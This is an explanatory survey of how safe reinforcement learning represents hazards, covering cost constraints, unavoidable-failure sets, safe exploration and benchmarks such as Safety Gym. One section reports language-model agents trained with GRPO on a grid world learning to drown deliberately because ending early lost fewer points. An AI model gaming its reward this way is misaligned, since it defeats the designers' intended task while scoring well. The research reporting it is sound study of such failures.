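# How reinforcement learning agents represent hazards and safety constraints

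## What must an agent know to stay out of danger?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a numerical score for the outcome. Over many attempts it comes to favour the actions that score well. Researchers would like to use the method on robots, cars and industrial plant, where some errors wreck the machine or injure someone. Safe reinforcement learning deals with those errors. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines it as learning to score well in problems where the agent must also perform reasonably, or respect safety constraints, "during the learning and/or deployment processes".

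To stay out of danger, an agent needs some signal, internal or external, that separates dangerous situations from harmless ones. Several quantities could provide this signal, but they would classify the same situation differently more often than one might expect. A toy problem is enough to show these differences and introduce the vocabulary.

### A cart and a barrier

A cart on a track is d cells from a barrier and moves towards it at v cells per step. At each step the cart brakes, coasts or accelerates, which changes its speed by −1, 0 or +1 respectively, and then it moves forward by its new speed. It cannot reverse, so braking at speed zero changes nothing. The cart fails when d ≤ 0.

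The pair (d, v) is the state, which describes the situation fully enough that the next state depends only on it and the agent's current action. The actions are braking, coasting and accelerating. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, or gives each action a probability. After every action the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. In this example, the cart's reward grows with its speed, so standing still earns nothing. The states, actions, rewards and the rule for moving from one state to the next make up a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical form of a reinforcement learning problem.

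Rewards arrive over time, and most methods count later ones for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the rate: a reward t steps away counts γ^t times its face value. Ten steps ahead, that is about 0.90 of face value at γ = 0.99 and about 0.35 at γ = 0.9. The agent looks for the policy π with the largest expected discounted sum,

J_R(π) = E[Σ γ^t r_t],

where r_t is the reward at step t and E stands for the average over whatever is random in the policy or the world. The value function V(s) is the same sum for an agent that starts in state s and follows π. Its companion Q(s, a) is the sum for an agent that starts in s, takes action a, and follows π only afterwards. For the best possible policy these quantities obey a recursion, the Bellman equation: Q(s, a) equals the immediate reward plus γ times the highest Q available in the next state. The recursion matters because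 it lets an agent improve its estimate of the distant future from one step of experience at a time, and much of the work on learned danger borrows it.

### Inside, near, and past saving

Nothing in these definitions mentions danger, so somebody has to add it. The simplest addition is a list of states in which the safety rule has already been broken, the failure set. For the cart it is every state with d ≤ 0. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, point out that an engineer often knows what belongs on the list: a robot colliding hard with its surroundings, a car on the wrong side of the road, a patient's blood glucose spiking. (Sign conventions vary. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, mark the failure set with a function that is positive inside it and zero outside, whereas the cart's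 d is positive outside.)

An agent that recognises only the failure set learns of its mistake when it hits the barrier. Watching for states near the failure set doesn't solve this, because a nearby state can be safe while a more distant one makes failure unavoidable. A cart at d = 3, v = 3 hits the barrier even if it brakes as hard as it can. Its speed drops to 2 and it rolls to d = 1, then its speed drops to 1 and it rolls to d = 0. A cart at d = 1, v = 1 is three times closer, but braking once reduces its speed to 0, and it can remain one cell from the barrier indefinitely.

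The general rule takes one line. A cart that brakes fully from speed v covers v − 1 cells, then v − 2, and so on down to zero, which adds up to a stopping distance of

(v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 + 0 = v(v − 1)/2.

The cart survives exactly when d is larger than this. No other sequence of actions does better, because coasting or accelerating at any step leaves the cart faster at that step and no slower later, so it never ends up further from the barrier. The states with d ≤ v(v − 1)/2 therefore form the unavoidable-failure set, from which no sequence of actions keeps the cart out of the failure set. Steven LaValle's textbook treatment, *The region of inevitable collision*, covers the continuous version, in which a unit mass with a maximum braking force of one needs a distance of v²/2 to stop. The cart needs slightly less because it slows down before it moves at each step. In both versions,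 the region in front of the barrier where a collision is unavoidable grows with the square of the speed.

In the states between those that are lost and those where nothing can go wrong in one step, the choice of action determines whether the cart can still stop. The table gives the values of d at which each action leaves the cart able to stop.

| Speed v | Stopping distance (lost at this d or less) | Only braking works | Braking or coasting works | Any action works |
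|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 1 | 2 or more |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2–3 | 4 or more |
| 2 | 1 | 2–3 | 4–6 | 7 or more |
| 3 | 3 | 4–6 | 7–10 | 11 or more |
| 4 | 6 | 7–10 | 11–15 | 16 or more |
| 5 | 10 | 11–15 | 16–21 | 22 or more |

Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, call the states in this band critical. They label a state supercritical if no policy can guarantee that the agent escapes damage, critical if some policy can but at least one available action would remove that guarantee, and safe if no available action would. Nearness to danger then means being one bad action away from losing the guarantee, rather than being a certain number of cells from a hazard. The cart at d = 1, v = 1 is critical by this definition, but Thomas and colleagues would call it safe because they sort states only by whether failure is avoidable. Both usages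 are valid, so readers should check which one a paper means by "safe".

Thomas and colleagues call the states in the unavoidable-failure set irrecoverable. Roboticists call them *Inevitable collision states*, a notion that also covers moving obstacles, and control theorists call the set a backward reachable tube. An engineer can specify the failure set without knowing how the machine moves, but the unavoidable-failure set depends on brakes, momentum and the rest of the dynamics, which is why Thomas and colleagues do not assume that anyone can specify it.

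The cart is also an easy case, because its set has a formula. LaValle describes a small aeroplane that flies into a cave with a complicated network of corridors. Only the rock is a hazard, but if the plane cannot turn round or get out, the unavoidable-failure set includes all the open air in the cave and the stretch of sky from which the plane can no longer avoid the entrance. He adds that for systems of any complexity, there is no practical way to determine this set accurately. Later work therefore often uses an approximation, or a region with a weaker property. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024), for instance, defines the safe set as the states from which some action always keeps the system within the set and out of the unsafe region. The cart's braking rule has this property because braking once from any d above the stopping distance leads to a state where d is still above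 the new stopping distance.

### Cost as a separate signal

The most common way to put danger into the mathematics is a cost function, a second signal alongside the reward. For the cart, c(s) is 1 when d ≤ 0 and 0 otherwise. The agent then solves a constrained Markov decision process: it maximises J_R(π) subject to

J_C(π) = E[Σ γ^t c(s_t)] ≤ β,

where s_t is the state at step t and β is the cost limit. *Safety Modulation* (2025) describes the limit as the maximum tolerance for safety violations and credits the framework to Eitan Altman's 1999 book on the subject. A problem may have several costs, each with its own limit. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, write it in this general form, in which the agent seeks the highest reward among the policies that respect every limit. Many papers let the cost depend on the action as well as the state, which changes little here.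 Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the constrained problem as the field's main formalism, and *SGPC* (2026) still starts from it.

The limit β applies to an average over runs. Suppose that γ = 0.99, that a policy crashes the cart at step 10 in one run out of twenty, and that a crash ends the run. Each crash contributes 0.99^10, or about 0.90, so J_C(π) is about 0.045. The policy satisfies the constraint if β is 0.05 and violates it if β is 0.04.

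Why bother with a second signal at all, when the designer could subtract a penalty from the reward for each crash? On paper the penalty can do the job. Thomas and colleagues treat failure as a state that the agent never leaves and that gives it a reward of −C at every step from then on, and they ask how large C must be for the best policy to avoid doomed states altogether. Let H be the largest number of steps that can pass between the choice that dooms the agent and the failure itself, counting the choice. The fatal choice earns at most the highest reward, r_max, for H steps and −C for ever after. A sound choice earns at least the lowest reward, r_min, for ever. Comparing the two discounted sums gives

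C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

Suppose the cart has a top speed of 10 and rewards between 0 and 1. A cart that has just become unable to stop can delay the crash for at most v − 1 further steps, so H = 10. At γ = 0.99 the penalty needs to exceed only about 0.11 per step. At γ = 0.5 it must exceed 1,023, because heavy discounting makes a crash ten steps away count for almost nothing. The right penalty depends on the discount factor, the range of the rewards and how long an agent can delay an unavoidable crash, so a designer who changes any of these has to set it again. A cost limit does not depend on the reward in this way. If the designer doubles the cart's reward for speed, β still allows the same amount of crashing. Besides the constrained form, García and Fernández survey other alternatives to the penalty, which maximise the worst-case return, or trade average return against its variance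 or against the probability of reaching an error state.

The cost signal alone does not solve the problem of the fast cart, because the cost is 0 both at d = 3, v = 3 and at d = 1, v = 1. Only the sum of future costs distinguishes the two states, and that sum depends on the policy. From d = 1, v = 1, a policy that brakes will incur no cost, while a policy that coasts will hit the barrier on the next step. A cost critic, which is a learned estimate of this sum, therefore evaluates a state under a particular policy.

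### Learning without crashing

An agent that is still learning has a harder problem than one with a finished policy, because it must try actions to find out what they do. In ε-greedy exploration, a standard method, the agent takes its best-known action most of the time and a random action with probability ε. Hans and colleagues observe that such methods are unsafe because a random choice can always be the fatal one. A cart at d = 4, v = 3 that has already learnt that braking is best needs three correct brakes in a row to stop. With ε = 0.1, it picks one of the two wrong actions at each step with probability 0.1 × 2/3, or about 0.067, and any wrong action here is fatal. It comes to rest with probability 0.933³, or about 0.81. Exploration therefore makes the cart crash almost one time in five from a state where the finished policy would never crash.

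Safety of the finished policy and safety during learning are thus separate demands, and a method can meet one without the other. Crashes during training matter little in a simulator but may be the main problem on a real machine. The announcement of OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of test environments, describes the ideal as a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any. This is hard to achieve. Thomas and colleagues note that agents which learn without a model of their surroundings typically have to break the safety rule a few times before they learn to follow it. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) nevertheless aims for zero violations during training.

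Safe exploration usually means avoiding failure while learning. Hans and colleagues had defined the problem by 2008, using a simulated gas turbine as their test. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) traced the problem to an assumption in most exploration algorithms that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, and so recover from any mistake. A crashed helicopter, for example, cannot recover. They proposed that an exploring agent should remain able to return to where it started, with a probability that the user chooses.

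The probability is needed because chance and ignorance blur the line that the cart's formula draws between doomed and salvageable states. Suppose that the brakes slip one time in a hundred and the cart then coasts. From d = 4, v = 3 it now stops with probability 0.99³, about 0.97. Under the definition of Hans and colleagues that state is lost, since no policy can guarantee escape. But so is the state of every moving cart, because its brakes might slip all the way to the barrier, and the definition therefore can't tell a driver which moving carts are in more danger. Moldovan and Abbeel argue that safety is a property of policies, not states. They construct a small problem in which a safe policy and an unsafe one both pass through the same state but differ in what the agent does there and how often it returns. For machines with predictable dynamics, dividing states into doomed and salvageable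 remains the clearer tool. Where chance plays a large part, a number attached to a state means little without the policy and the probability of failure it refers to.

### Four signals

An agent, or the engineer who builds it, can draw on four kinds of signal. Distance is the number of cells or steps between a state and the failure set. For the cart at d = 3, v = 3, it is three cells, or two steps with full braking. Cost registers a failure when it occurs, and its expected discounted sum measures how much future failure to expect under a given policy. The safety value is the smallest margin the agent will have if it acts as safely as possible from now on. For the cart, this is d − v(v − 1)/2, which is 0 at d = 3, v = 3 and 1 at d = 1, v = 1. A shield is a component, computed from a model of the environment, that blocks or replaces actions that would break a stated safety rule. With a shield,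 a cart at d = 4, v = 3 could only brake.

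## Which grid worlds and navigation tasks test hazard avoidance?

The cart in the previous section has one barrier and a formula for its stopping distance. To test a learning method, researchers need worlds whose rules the agent has to discover and a way to count its failures. They have mostly used small grids, where the agent moves one cell at a time, and simulated robots that drive or walk across a floor scattered with obstacles. A failure usually ends the attempt on a grid, but the robots continue after each one, so the failure counts are hard to compare.

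### Water and lava on a grid

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced nine small worlds, each built around one safety problem. The researchers intended them as minimal checks, reasoning that an algorithm that misbehaves in a toy world is unlikely to behave well in a real one. Each grid is at most ten cells by ten, and the agent can move up, down, left or right. The agent loses one point per step. Reaching the goal earns 50 points and ends the episode (one attempt at the task). Episodes last at most 100 steps.

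One of the nine, island navigation, tests safe exploration. A robot has to cross an island to reach a goal, and it breaks if it enters the water, which ends the episode. Besides the grid, the agent receives its Manhattan distance to the nearest water cell, which is the number of horizontal and vertical moves between them. Because the robot has no momentum and moves one cell at a time, this spatial distance is also the fewest steps in which it could reach the water. Leike and colleagues require the distance to stay above zero at all times, including during learning. The island doesn't pose the cart's main difficulty, because a robot on land can always step back the way it came, so no land cell belongs to the unavoidable-failure set.

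Lava world tests how an agent handles a change in the map. The agent learns to cross a lava lake by a bridge, and the experimenters then move the bridge one cell up or down. Leike and colleagues describe two ways the agent can survive this. It can watch where the lava is and steer around it, or it can learn the route that stays as far as possible from the lava in training, so that a small shift does no harm even if the agent doesn't know about it.

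"AI Safety Gridworlds" tested two algorithms that were recent at the time, A2C and Rainbow. A2C improves its policy using only experience generated by the current policy, while Rainbow learns Q-values and can reuse experience from older policies. Each algorithm trained for 1 million steps in each world, with 20 random seeds. The results exclude the worst 25% of runs, mainly because A2C was unstable.

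Both algorithms learned to reach the goal on the island, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times. Each of those steps ends an episode, and on a real island each would mean a broken robot. Neither algorithm could handle constraints, so both ignored the distance signal. Supplying a hazard distance therefore achieves nothing by itself, but the experiment did not test whether an agent that used the distance would enter the water less often. (The next section describes a later experiment that adds the distance to the agent's input.) Dropping a quarter of the runs also matters more here than in an ordinary benchmark, because a safety engineer would most want to see the worst runs.

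In lava world, the average return after the lava changed position was −72.5 for Rainbow and −78.5 for A2C. The agents received a numerical code for every cell of the grid, so their input included the lava's new position. Some still ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the entire episode.

The averages do not show how often each of these happened. A stall, meaning an episode spent against a wall, scores −100. In a later study of the same world, a typical fall into the lava scored −55 and a successful crossing scored 40. With those values, three falls for every two stalls would average −73, while four stalls for every successful crossing would average −72 with no falls. A safety test should report falls separately, just as Leike and colleagues plotted the number of steps into water for the island.

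A perfect score on either grid would show little about how an agent handles other hazards. Leike and colleagues write that a test suite can reveal a problem but can't prove that there is none, and they asked for successors with three dimensions and realistic physics. Some later work still used grids, including Minigrid Safe, which comes up again in connection with shields.

### Language models on the same grids

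Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, reused the grids to test agents built on language models. They presented each world as text and told the model which symbol represented it and which four moves it could make, but did not mention the goal, the scoring or the hazards. They also cut the episodes to 50 steps. Four models attempted each world 100 times without any training in it: OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini, and the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-235B. All four date from 2025 and newer models have overtaken them, so their scores do not show what language models can do now.

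| Model | Island navigation (best possible about 45) | Lava world (best possible about 40) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.7 | −34.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 46.0 | −34.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 45.2 | −54.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 45.5 | −6.5 |

Leike and colleagues designed the island to measure how many robots an agent breaks while it learns. These models did no learning there, so their near-perfect scores don't measure that. The scores show that knowledge acquired elsewhere can replace dangerous trial and error when the hazard is easy to recognise. The lava test also measured something different for these models. They had never practised on the original layout, so moving the bridge could not disrupt a learned route, and their task was to read an unfamiliar map correctly.

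Language models often misread the grid. Assuming a crossing earns about 40 points and a fall loses about 55, GPT-5-mini crossed in roughly one episode out of five and Qwen3-235B-Thinking in about half. Çağatan and Zhao print one of GPT-5-mini's failures step by step. The model recognised the lava and moved down below it and then right, planning to come up on the far side. At step 5 it reasoned that it was "directly underneath the clear gap to the right of the lava". It had miscounted its column and was still beneath a lava tile, so its next move up ended the episode with a total of −55. In another episode, the same model went round the same obstacle and reached the goal in ten steps.

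This model correctly identified the hazard and the need to avoid it, but its estimate of its own position was wrong, and the plan based on that estimate was fatal. The prompts did not include a signal such as the island's distance to water, which would have helped because it comes from the environment and does not depend on the model's ability to count columns in a block of text.

Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models in these worlds, using versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and a reinforcement learning method called GRPO. GRPO samples several attempts from the same starting point and reinforces those that score better than the rest. In lava world, this worked at every model size. On the island, the models with up to 7 billion parameters learned to walk into the water. They seem to have mistaken it for the goal, since both end the episode. The scoring encouraged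 this mistake, because an agent that drowns after two steps loses about 2 points, while one that wanders for 50 steps without finding the goal loses 50. In one of its three runs, the largest model learned to reach the goal and scored about 45.

Ending the episode at the first failure gave the agent a reason to fail here, because a drowned agent stops losing points. Thomas and colleagues calculated that a failure penalty of zero is too small to prevent this. Lava world prevents it by deducting about 50 points for a fall. To interpret a score from a world where failure ends the episode, readers therefore need to know how many points the agent would have lost by staying alive.

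### Robots among obstacles

Safety Gym moved the problem from grids to continuous motion. Ray and colleagues built it on MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and supplied three robots. Point can turn and move forwards or backwards, Car has two independently driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs with three controls in each. The robots face three tasks:

- In Goal, the robot drives to a marked area, and a new one appears elsewhere each time it arrives.
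- In Button, it has to press whichever of several buttons is currently highlighted.
- In Push, it has to move a box into a marked area.

Safety Gym places several kinds of hazard between the robot and its task. It uses the name "hazards" only for circles on the floor that the robot must not enter, though they are not solid and it can drive through them. Vases are fragile objects that the robot must not touch or move, pillars are rigid obstacles, and gremlins are fast-moving objects. In the Button task, pressing the wrong button is also unsafe. Each combination of robot and task has three levels, with no unsafe elements at level 0, some at level 1 and many at level 2, which gives 18 environments with constraints and 9 without. The simulator rearranges the layout at the start of every episode, so an agent can't succeed by memorising one safe path, as it could on the fixed island. A good score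 therefore shows that the agent can avoid familiar objects in new arrangements, though not that it can avoid new kinds of object.

In Safety Gym, the cost at each step is 1 if the robot is doing anything unsafe, however many things it is touching, and 0 otherwise. Unsafe behavior has no other consequence, and the episode continues to 1,000 steps. Users choose their own cost limit. Ray and colleagues set it at 25 per episode in their experiments, and later researchers have often kept this figure, which allows a robot to be unsafe for 2.5% of its steps.

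On the island, the robot can fail only once per episode, so the total cost is at most 1 and its average is the fraction of episodes that end in failure. In Safety Gym, an average of 25 could mean that the robot spends 25 steps inside a hazard in every episode, or that it avoids hazards in nine episodes out of ten and spends 250 steps inside them in the tenth. Both robots satisfy the limit, but the difference between them matters for safety.

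Costs that can repeat suit damage that accumulates, such as wear or radiation exposure, but are a poor fit for a collision with a person, where the first contact is what matters. They also make learning easier, because an agent that enters a circle by mistake keeps collecting information about it, while an agent on the island must start again after the same mistake.

Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the cost rate, which is the total cost over training divided by the number of steps, along with the final policy's average reward and cost. A run that stayed exactly at the limit throughout would have a cost rate of 0.025. That would mean 250,000 unsafe steps for Point or Car, which trained for 10 million steps, and 2.5 million for Doggo, which trained for 100 million. All of those steps would be violations under the island task's standard, which is that the distance to water must never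 reach zero.

The baseline experiments compared algorithms that optimise only reward, represented by the standard method PPO, with algorithms designed to limit cost as well. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian add a penalty for cost and adjust its size during training, while CPO (constrained policy optimisation) includes the limit in the calculation of each update. The table gives averages over the 18 constrained environments, scaled so that PPO is 1 in each column. The excess is the amount by which the final policy's cost goes over the limit.

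| Algorithm | Reward | Excess over the cost limit | Cost rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The two Lagrangian methods came close to meeting the cost limit but lost between two thirds and three quarters of the reward. With Doggo they lost nearly all of it, although the robot learned to walk and reach its goals when trained with unconstrained PPO. A low cost alone therefore doesn't show that an agent has learned to avoid hazards, because a robot that hardly moves will rarely touch one.

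### The lidar as a distance signal

A real lidar measures distances with laser beams. Safety Gym's robots carry simulated lidars that each detect one kind of object, so a robot may have one for hazard circles, another for vases and a third for the goal. The software can compute the readings in two ways. Natural lidar traces rays through the simulated scene. According to the documentation of Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, it returns the distance to whatever a ray meets, or −1 if it meets nothing. Pseudo-lidar, the default in Safety Gym, instead goes through the list of objects, calculates the direction and distance of each, and fills in the reading for that direction.

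In the first constrained level of the Goal task, Safety-Gymnasium gives each lidar 16 directions and a maximum range of 3 metres. Each direction, or bin, covers 22.5 degrees. For an object whose centre is at distance d, and a maximum range D, the reading is

o = max(0, D − d)/D.

A bin's reading is 0 when no object is within its 3-metre range and rises towards 1 as an object gets closer. If several objects lie in the same bin, the nearest one sets the value. For example, if the centre of a hazard circle is 0.9 metres away, the bin that points towards it reads (3 − 0.9)/3 = 0.7. At 0.3 metres, it would read 0.9.

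Pseudo-lidar's scale suits a neural network better than natural lidar's. Natural lidar reads 0 for an object at the point of contact and −1 for an empty direction, so the most dangerous case and the safest one have adjacent values. Ray and colleagues wanted small changes in the robot's situation to produce small changes in its input, and pseudo-lidar comes closer to that.

The lidar formula measures the distance to an object's centre and ignores the object's size. In the code of OmniSafe, a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, hazard circles have a size of 0.2 metres, which is the distance from the centre at which cost begins. A robot therefore starts to incur cost when a lidar bin reads about 0.93. If a designer doubled the radius, cost would begin at 0.87, but the lidar would give the same readings as before at every position, so an agent trained on the small circles would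 drive into the large ones. This is not a problem when the circles have a fixed size, because the agent can learn the threshold from experience. For long walls or irregular obstacles, the distance to a central point would be a poor guide, and the agent would need a sensor that measures the distance to the surface.

The lidar also doesn't label anything as dangerous. The first constrained level of the Goal task contains a vase that the robot may hit at no cost, and the vase lidar reports it on the same 0-to-1 scale that the hazard lidar uses for the circles. Only the cost signal distinguishes the harmless vase from the hazardous circles, so the agent has to learn which of its 48 lidar readings matter. Like the cart, it must also account for its own speed, which a separate sensor measures.

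### Scores on Safety-Gymnasium

Safety Gym depended on an interface between MuJoCo and Python that was no longer maintained after 2021. Ji and colleagues rebuilt the suite as Safety-Gymnasium, which uses MuJoCo directly. They added two robots (a racing car and a four-legged "ant"). They also added tasks that rely on camera images, tasks for several agents, and tasks without obstacles in which the cost depends on speed.

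They also published scores for a range of algorithms with the usual limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode. The next table uses their results on the first constrained level of Goal and Button for PPO, which ignores cost, and eight algorithms that try to limit it. The cost columns show PPO's cost as a multiple of the limit, so a value of 2 means 50 unsafe steps per episode. The reward columns show the highest reward that any of the eight earned while staying within the limit, as a fraction of PPO's reward.

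| Robot | Goal: PPO's cost, in multiples of the limit | Goal: best reward within the limit | Button: PPO's cost, in multiples of the limit | Button: best reward within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 1.93 | 0.72 | 6.06 | 0.00 |
| Car | 2.38 | 0.55 | 16.09 | 0.01 |
| Racecar | 4.26 | 1.19 | 13.73 | none within the limit |
| Doggo | 2.28 | 0.30 | 7.57 | 0.02 |
| Ant | 1.81 | 0.29 | 4.42 | 0.10 |

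On the Goal task, for each robot, at least one algorithm stayed within the limit and still earned a worthwhile reward, and with the racing car that reward was higher than PPO's. On the Button task, none of the eight algorithms stayed within the limit while earning more than a tenth of PPO's reward. PPO drove the Car robot into something unsafe in about 40% of steps, which suggests that the most direct way to do the task goes through the hazards.

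These results are from 2023, and later methods have brought the cost close to zero on some of these tasks, a result covered in the later discussion of cost limits. The scores also depend on programming details. Ji and colleagues ran CPO from three code libraries on the Goal task with the Point robot, and the average cost was 1.10, 1.99 and 2.05 times the limit. A difference of that size between two papers may therefore reflect the code as much as the method.

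Moving hazards are probably one reason for the gap between the two tasks. Goal has only stationary circles at this level, while Button adds moving gremlins. Button also adds wrong buttons, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of movement. The cart could always stay safe by stopping in time, and so can a robot among stationary circles. But stopping doesn't protect a robot in a gremlin's path, and it may have to speed up to get out of the way. The unavoidable-failure set then depends on where the gremlin is going as well as on how fast the robot can brake.

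A gremlin 0.9 metres away produces a lidar reading of 0.7 whether it is approaching or leaving. An agent could tell the difference by comparing successive readings, but the networks that Ray and colleagues trained choose each action from the current input alone. A good score on the stationary tasks is therefore evidence that an agent can steer around stationary objects, but gives little reason to expect that it can predict where a moving one will be.

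## How can an agent learn how many steps it is from a hazard?

A moving agent would get more use from knowing how many actions it has left before it does something unsafe than from the distance in metres that a lidar measures. No sensor provides that number, because it depends on how the machine moves and on what the agent does next. But the agent can learn it from its own failures. Once a robot has driven into a hazard, its log records where it was one step earlier, two steps earlier and so on. A neural network can learn from this data to recognise similar situations in advance.

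### Fear of the last few steps

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, used this idea to address forgetting in deep Q-networks (DQNs). A DQN estimates Q-values with a neural network and learns from a replay buffer, a store of past experience. Once it learns to avoid a catastrophe, it stops producing examples of it. The old examples drop out of the buffer, the Q-values of the dangerous states drift, and the agent returns to those states and fails again. A large penalty for failing doesn't help, because the penalty leaves the buffer along with the examples.

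Their remedy adds a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability F(s) that a catastrophe will follow state s within k steps. They call k the fear radius. When an episode ends in catastrophe, the last k states go into a danger buffer and the earlier ones into a safe buffer. The fear model trains on equal numbers from each, with labels 1 and 0. Catastrophes are rare enough for the danger buffer to keep every example. The DQN then learns from the target

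r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′),

where s′ is the next state and λ, the fear factor, sets the size of the penalty.

One test, Adventure Seeker, puts a player on a hill whose positions run from 0 to 1. Each turn moves the player 0.01 up or down, plus some random noise. Higher positions earn more reward, but a player who goes past the top falls off. An ordinary DQN soon learned to play well, but after further training it always walked uphill. Agents trained with a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 40 stopped falling within 14 attempts.

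Lipton and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the fear penalty can lower the average reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy is in the danger zone for at most a fraction ε of the time, the loss is at most λε. With λ = 40, this limit is uninformative once ε reaches 2.5%, because the permitted loss then equals the highest possible reward. The hill may well be such a case, because the reward rises all the way to the edge. A player who accepts a small risk for more height would probably stand within five steps of it.

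In Cart-Pole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, performance depended heavily on the fear radius. With a short radius, some agents survived for millions of steps while others failed repeatedly. In the bad runs, the fear model gave a probability above zero only in the last five moves before a failure, too late to save the pole. In the better runs, it often gave values between 0.1 and 0.5, a graded warning that left time to react. Lipton and colleagues settled on a radius of 20. The radius has to exceed the time the agent needs to recover, so someone has to know that time or find it by trial and error.

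On each of three Atari games, where every lost life counted as a catastrophe, agents trained with the fear penalty scored higher than plain DQNs. In Seaquest, however, they lost lives about as often as the plain DQNs did.

Giammona and Neuberg's undated prototype, *Safety Distance*, uses a hand-written rule instead of learning from failures. The rule assumes that places where some quantity changes sharply, such as the edge of a pit or the path of a fast car, are probably dangerous. In an adapted version of the lava world, the program calculates the agent's distance from such changes and adds it to the reward, at test time only. Giammona and Neuberg had no time to connect a learning algorithm, so the demonstration shows an agent walking at random, with its safety distance displayed alongside. It therefore offers no evidence that the rule prevents falls. The rule could also easily mark safe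 places as dangerous, since a goal tile differs sharply from the floor around it. But the prototype is meant to make an agent cautious about hazards it has never met, which methods based on past failures cannot easily do.

### The island with the distance supplied

The island agents of Leike and colleagues received their distance to the water but didn't use it. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when an agent can use it. They trained DQNs on four versions of the island, with different starting points, goals and water cells, and picked one at random for each episode so that an agent couldn't memorise a route. Every agent received an image of the whole grid, and some also received the true Manhattan distance to the nearest water cell. Drowning ended the episode with a heavy penalty.

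The agents without the distance to the water learned to avoid drowning by moving back and forth between two or three cells near the start until time ran out. Their Q-values were low everywhere on the island. The agents with the distance gave low values to cells beside the water and high values to cells three steps away. They explored more of the island and learned to reach the goal.

The picture already shows where the water is, so in principle the distance adds no information. But supplying it means the network doesn't have to extract it from the picture while early penalties are lowering the value it assigns to everything the agent has seen. Mani and colleagues attribute the timid behaviour to primacy bias, the lasting influence of early experience on what a network learns later. A known remedy is to reset the network from time to time, but when they tried this on a DQN, the agent failed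 far more often during training and hardly performed better.

### Counting back from each failure

Outside a grid, nobody can supply the true number of steps to a hazard, so Mani and colleagues train a network to estimate it. After each episode, their program labels every state with its steps-to-cost, the number of actions the agent took from there before it entered an unsafe state. The largest possible label is H, the safety horizon. Suppose H is 8 and the agent enters a hazard at step 20. The state at step 19 gets the label 1, the state at step 18 gets 2, and so on back to step 13, which gets 7. All earlier states get 8, as does every state in an episode where the agent never enters a hazard.

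The network, called the steps-to-cost model, ends in a softmax, a function that turns its outputs into probabilities that sum to 1. Each probability p_t(s) is the estimated chance that the agent will enter an unsafe state exactly t steps after s, except that the last one, p_H(s), stands for staying safe throughout the horizon. For a state with label δ, the training loss is

−log p_δ(s).

The loss is about 0.69 if the model gave the correct label a probability of 0.5, and 2.30 if it gave 0.1. The average loss is lowest when the probabilities match the frequencies in the data. Suppose an agent visited a state ten times, failed two steps later on three visits, and stayed safe on the other seven. The best output is then 0.3 for two steps and 0.7 for the horizon. Averaging the ten labels would instead give 6.2 steps, which was not the result of any visit.

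Mani and colleagues used a horizon of 80 steps for the Safety Gym tasks and 40 elsewhere, and grouped the steps into bins of four. This shortens the output to 20 or 10 numbers, but the output then doesn't distinguish a collision one step away from one three steps away. On a driving simulator, smaller bins worked better, and longer horizons helped up to about 50 steps.

The agent receives these probabilities along with its normal observation. They don't block any action or change the reward, so the agent has to learn how to respond to them. With intrinsic fear, by contrast, the designer chooses λ, which sets how much a warning counts.

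Mani and colleagues describe the model as learning from the agent's entire experience, including what it did under earlier policies, but their implementation keeps a fixed-size buffer and discards the oldest episodes when it is full. The buffer is a compromise between using data from the current policy alone, which would cover few states, and keeping a complete history, which would be full of behaviour the agent has since abandoned. Whichever data is used, the labels record what the agent did in a state rather than the best it could have done. This makes little difference for a car in the wrong lane, which they give as an example of a state that is dangerous under any policy, but a large difference for the cart.

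### Higher scores and slightly fewer failures

Mani and colleagues added the model to several existing algorithms. The table shows results for four of them on the first constrained level of Safety Gym's Goal and Button tasks, with the Point robot. CPO comes from the Safety Gym baselines. TRPO-PID adjusts a penalty for cost with a feedback controller, SauteRL adds the remaining cost allowance to the agent's input, and CRPO switches between raising reward and lowering cost. Each cell gives the original algorithm's result first, then the result with steps-to-cost added. The figures are averages over five runs, and unsafe steps are counted over all of training.

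| Algorithm | Goal: return | Goal: unsafe steps per 100 | Button: return | Button: unsafe steps per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 6.25 → 11.63 | 1.61 → 1.49 | 0.91 → 2.21 | 1.64 → 1.53 |
| TRPO-PID | 2.96 → 7.31 | 1.09 → 1.07 | 0.15 → 1.38 | 1.13 → 1.08 |
| SauteRL | 3.63 → 4.46 | 1.08 → 1.05 | −1.45 → −1.01 | 1.09 → 1.04 |
| CRPO | 7.49 → 10.49 | 1.58 → 1.51 | 1.47 → 3.12 | 1.58 → 1.53 |

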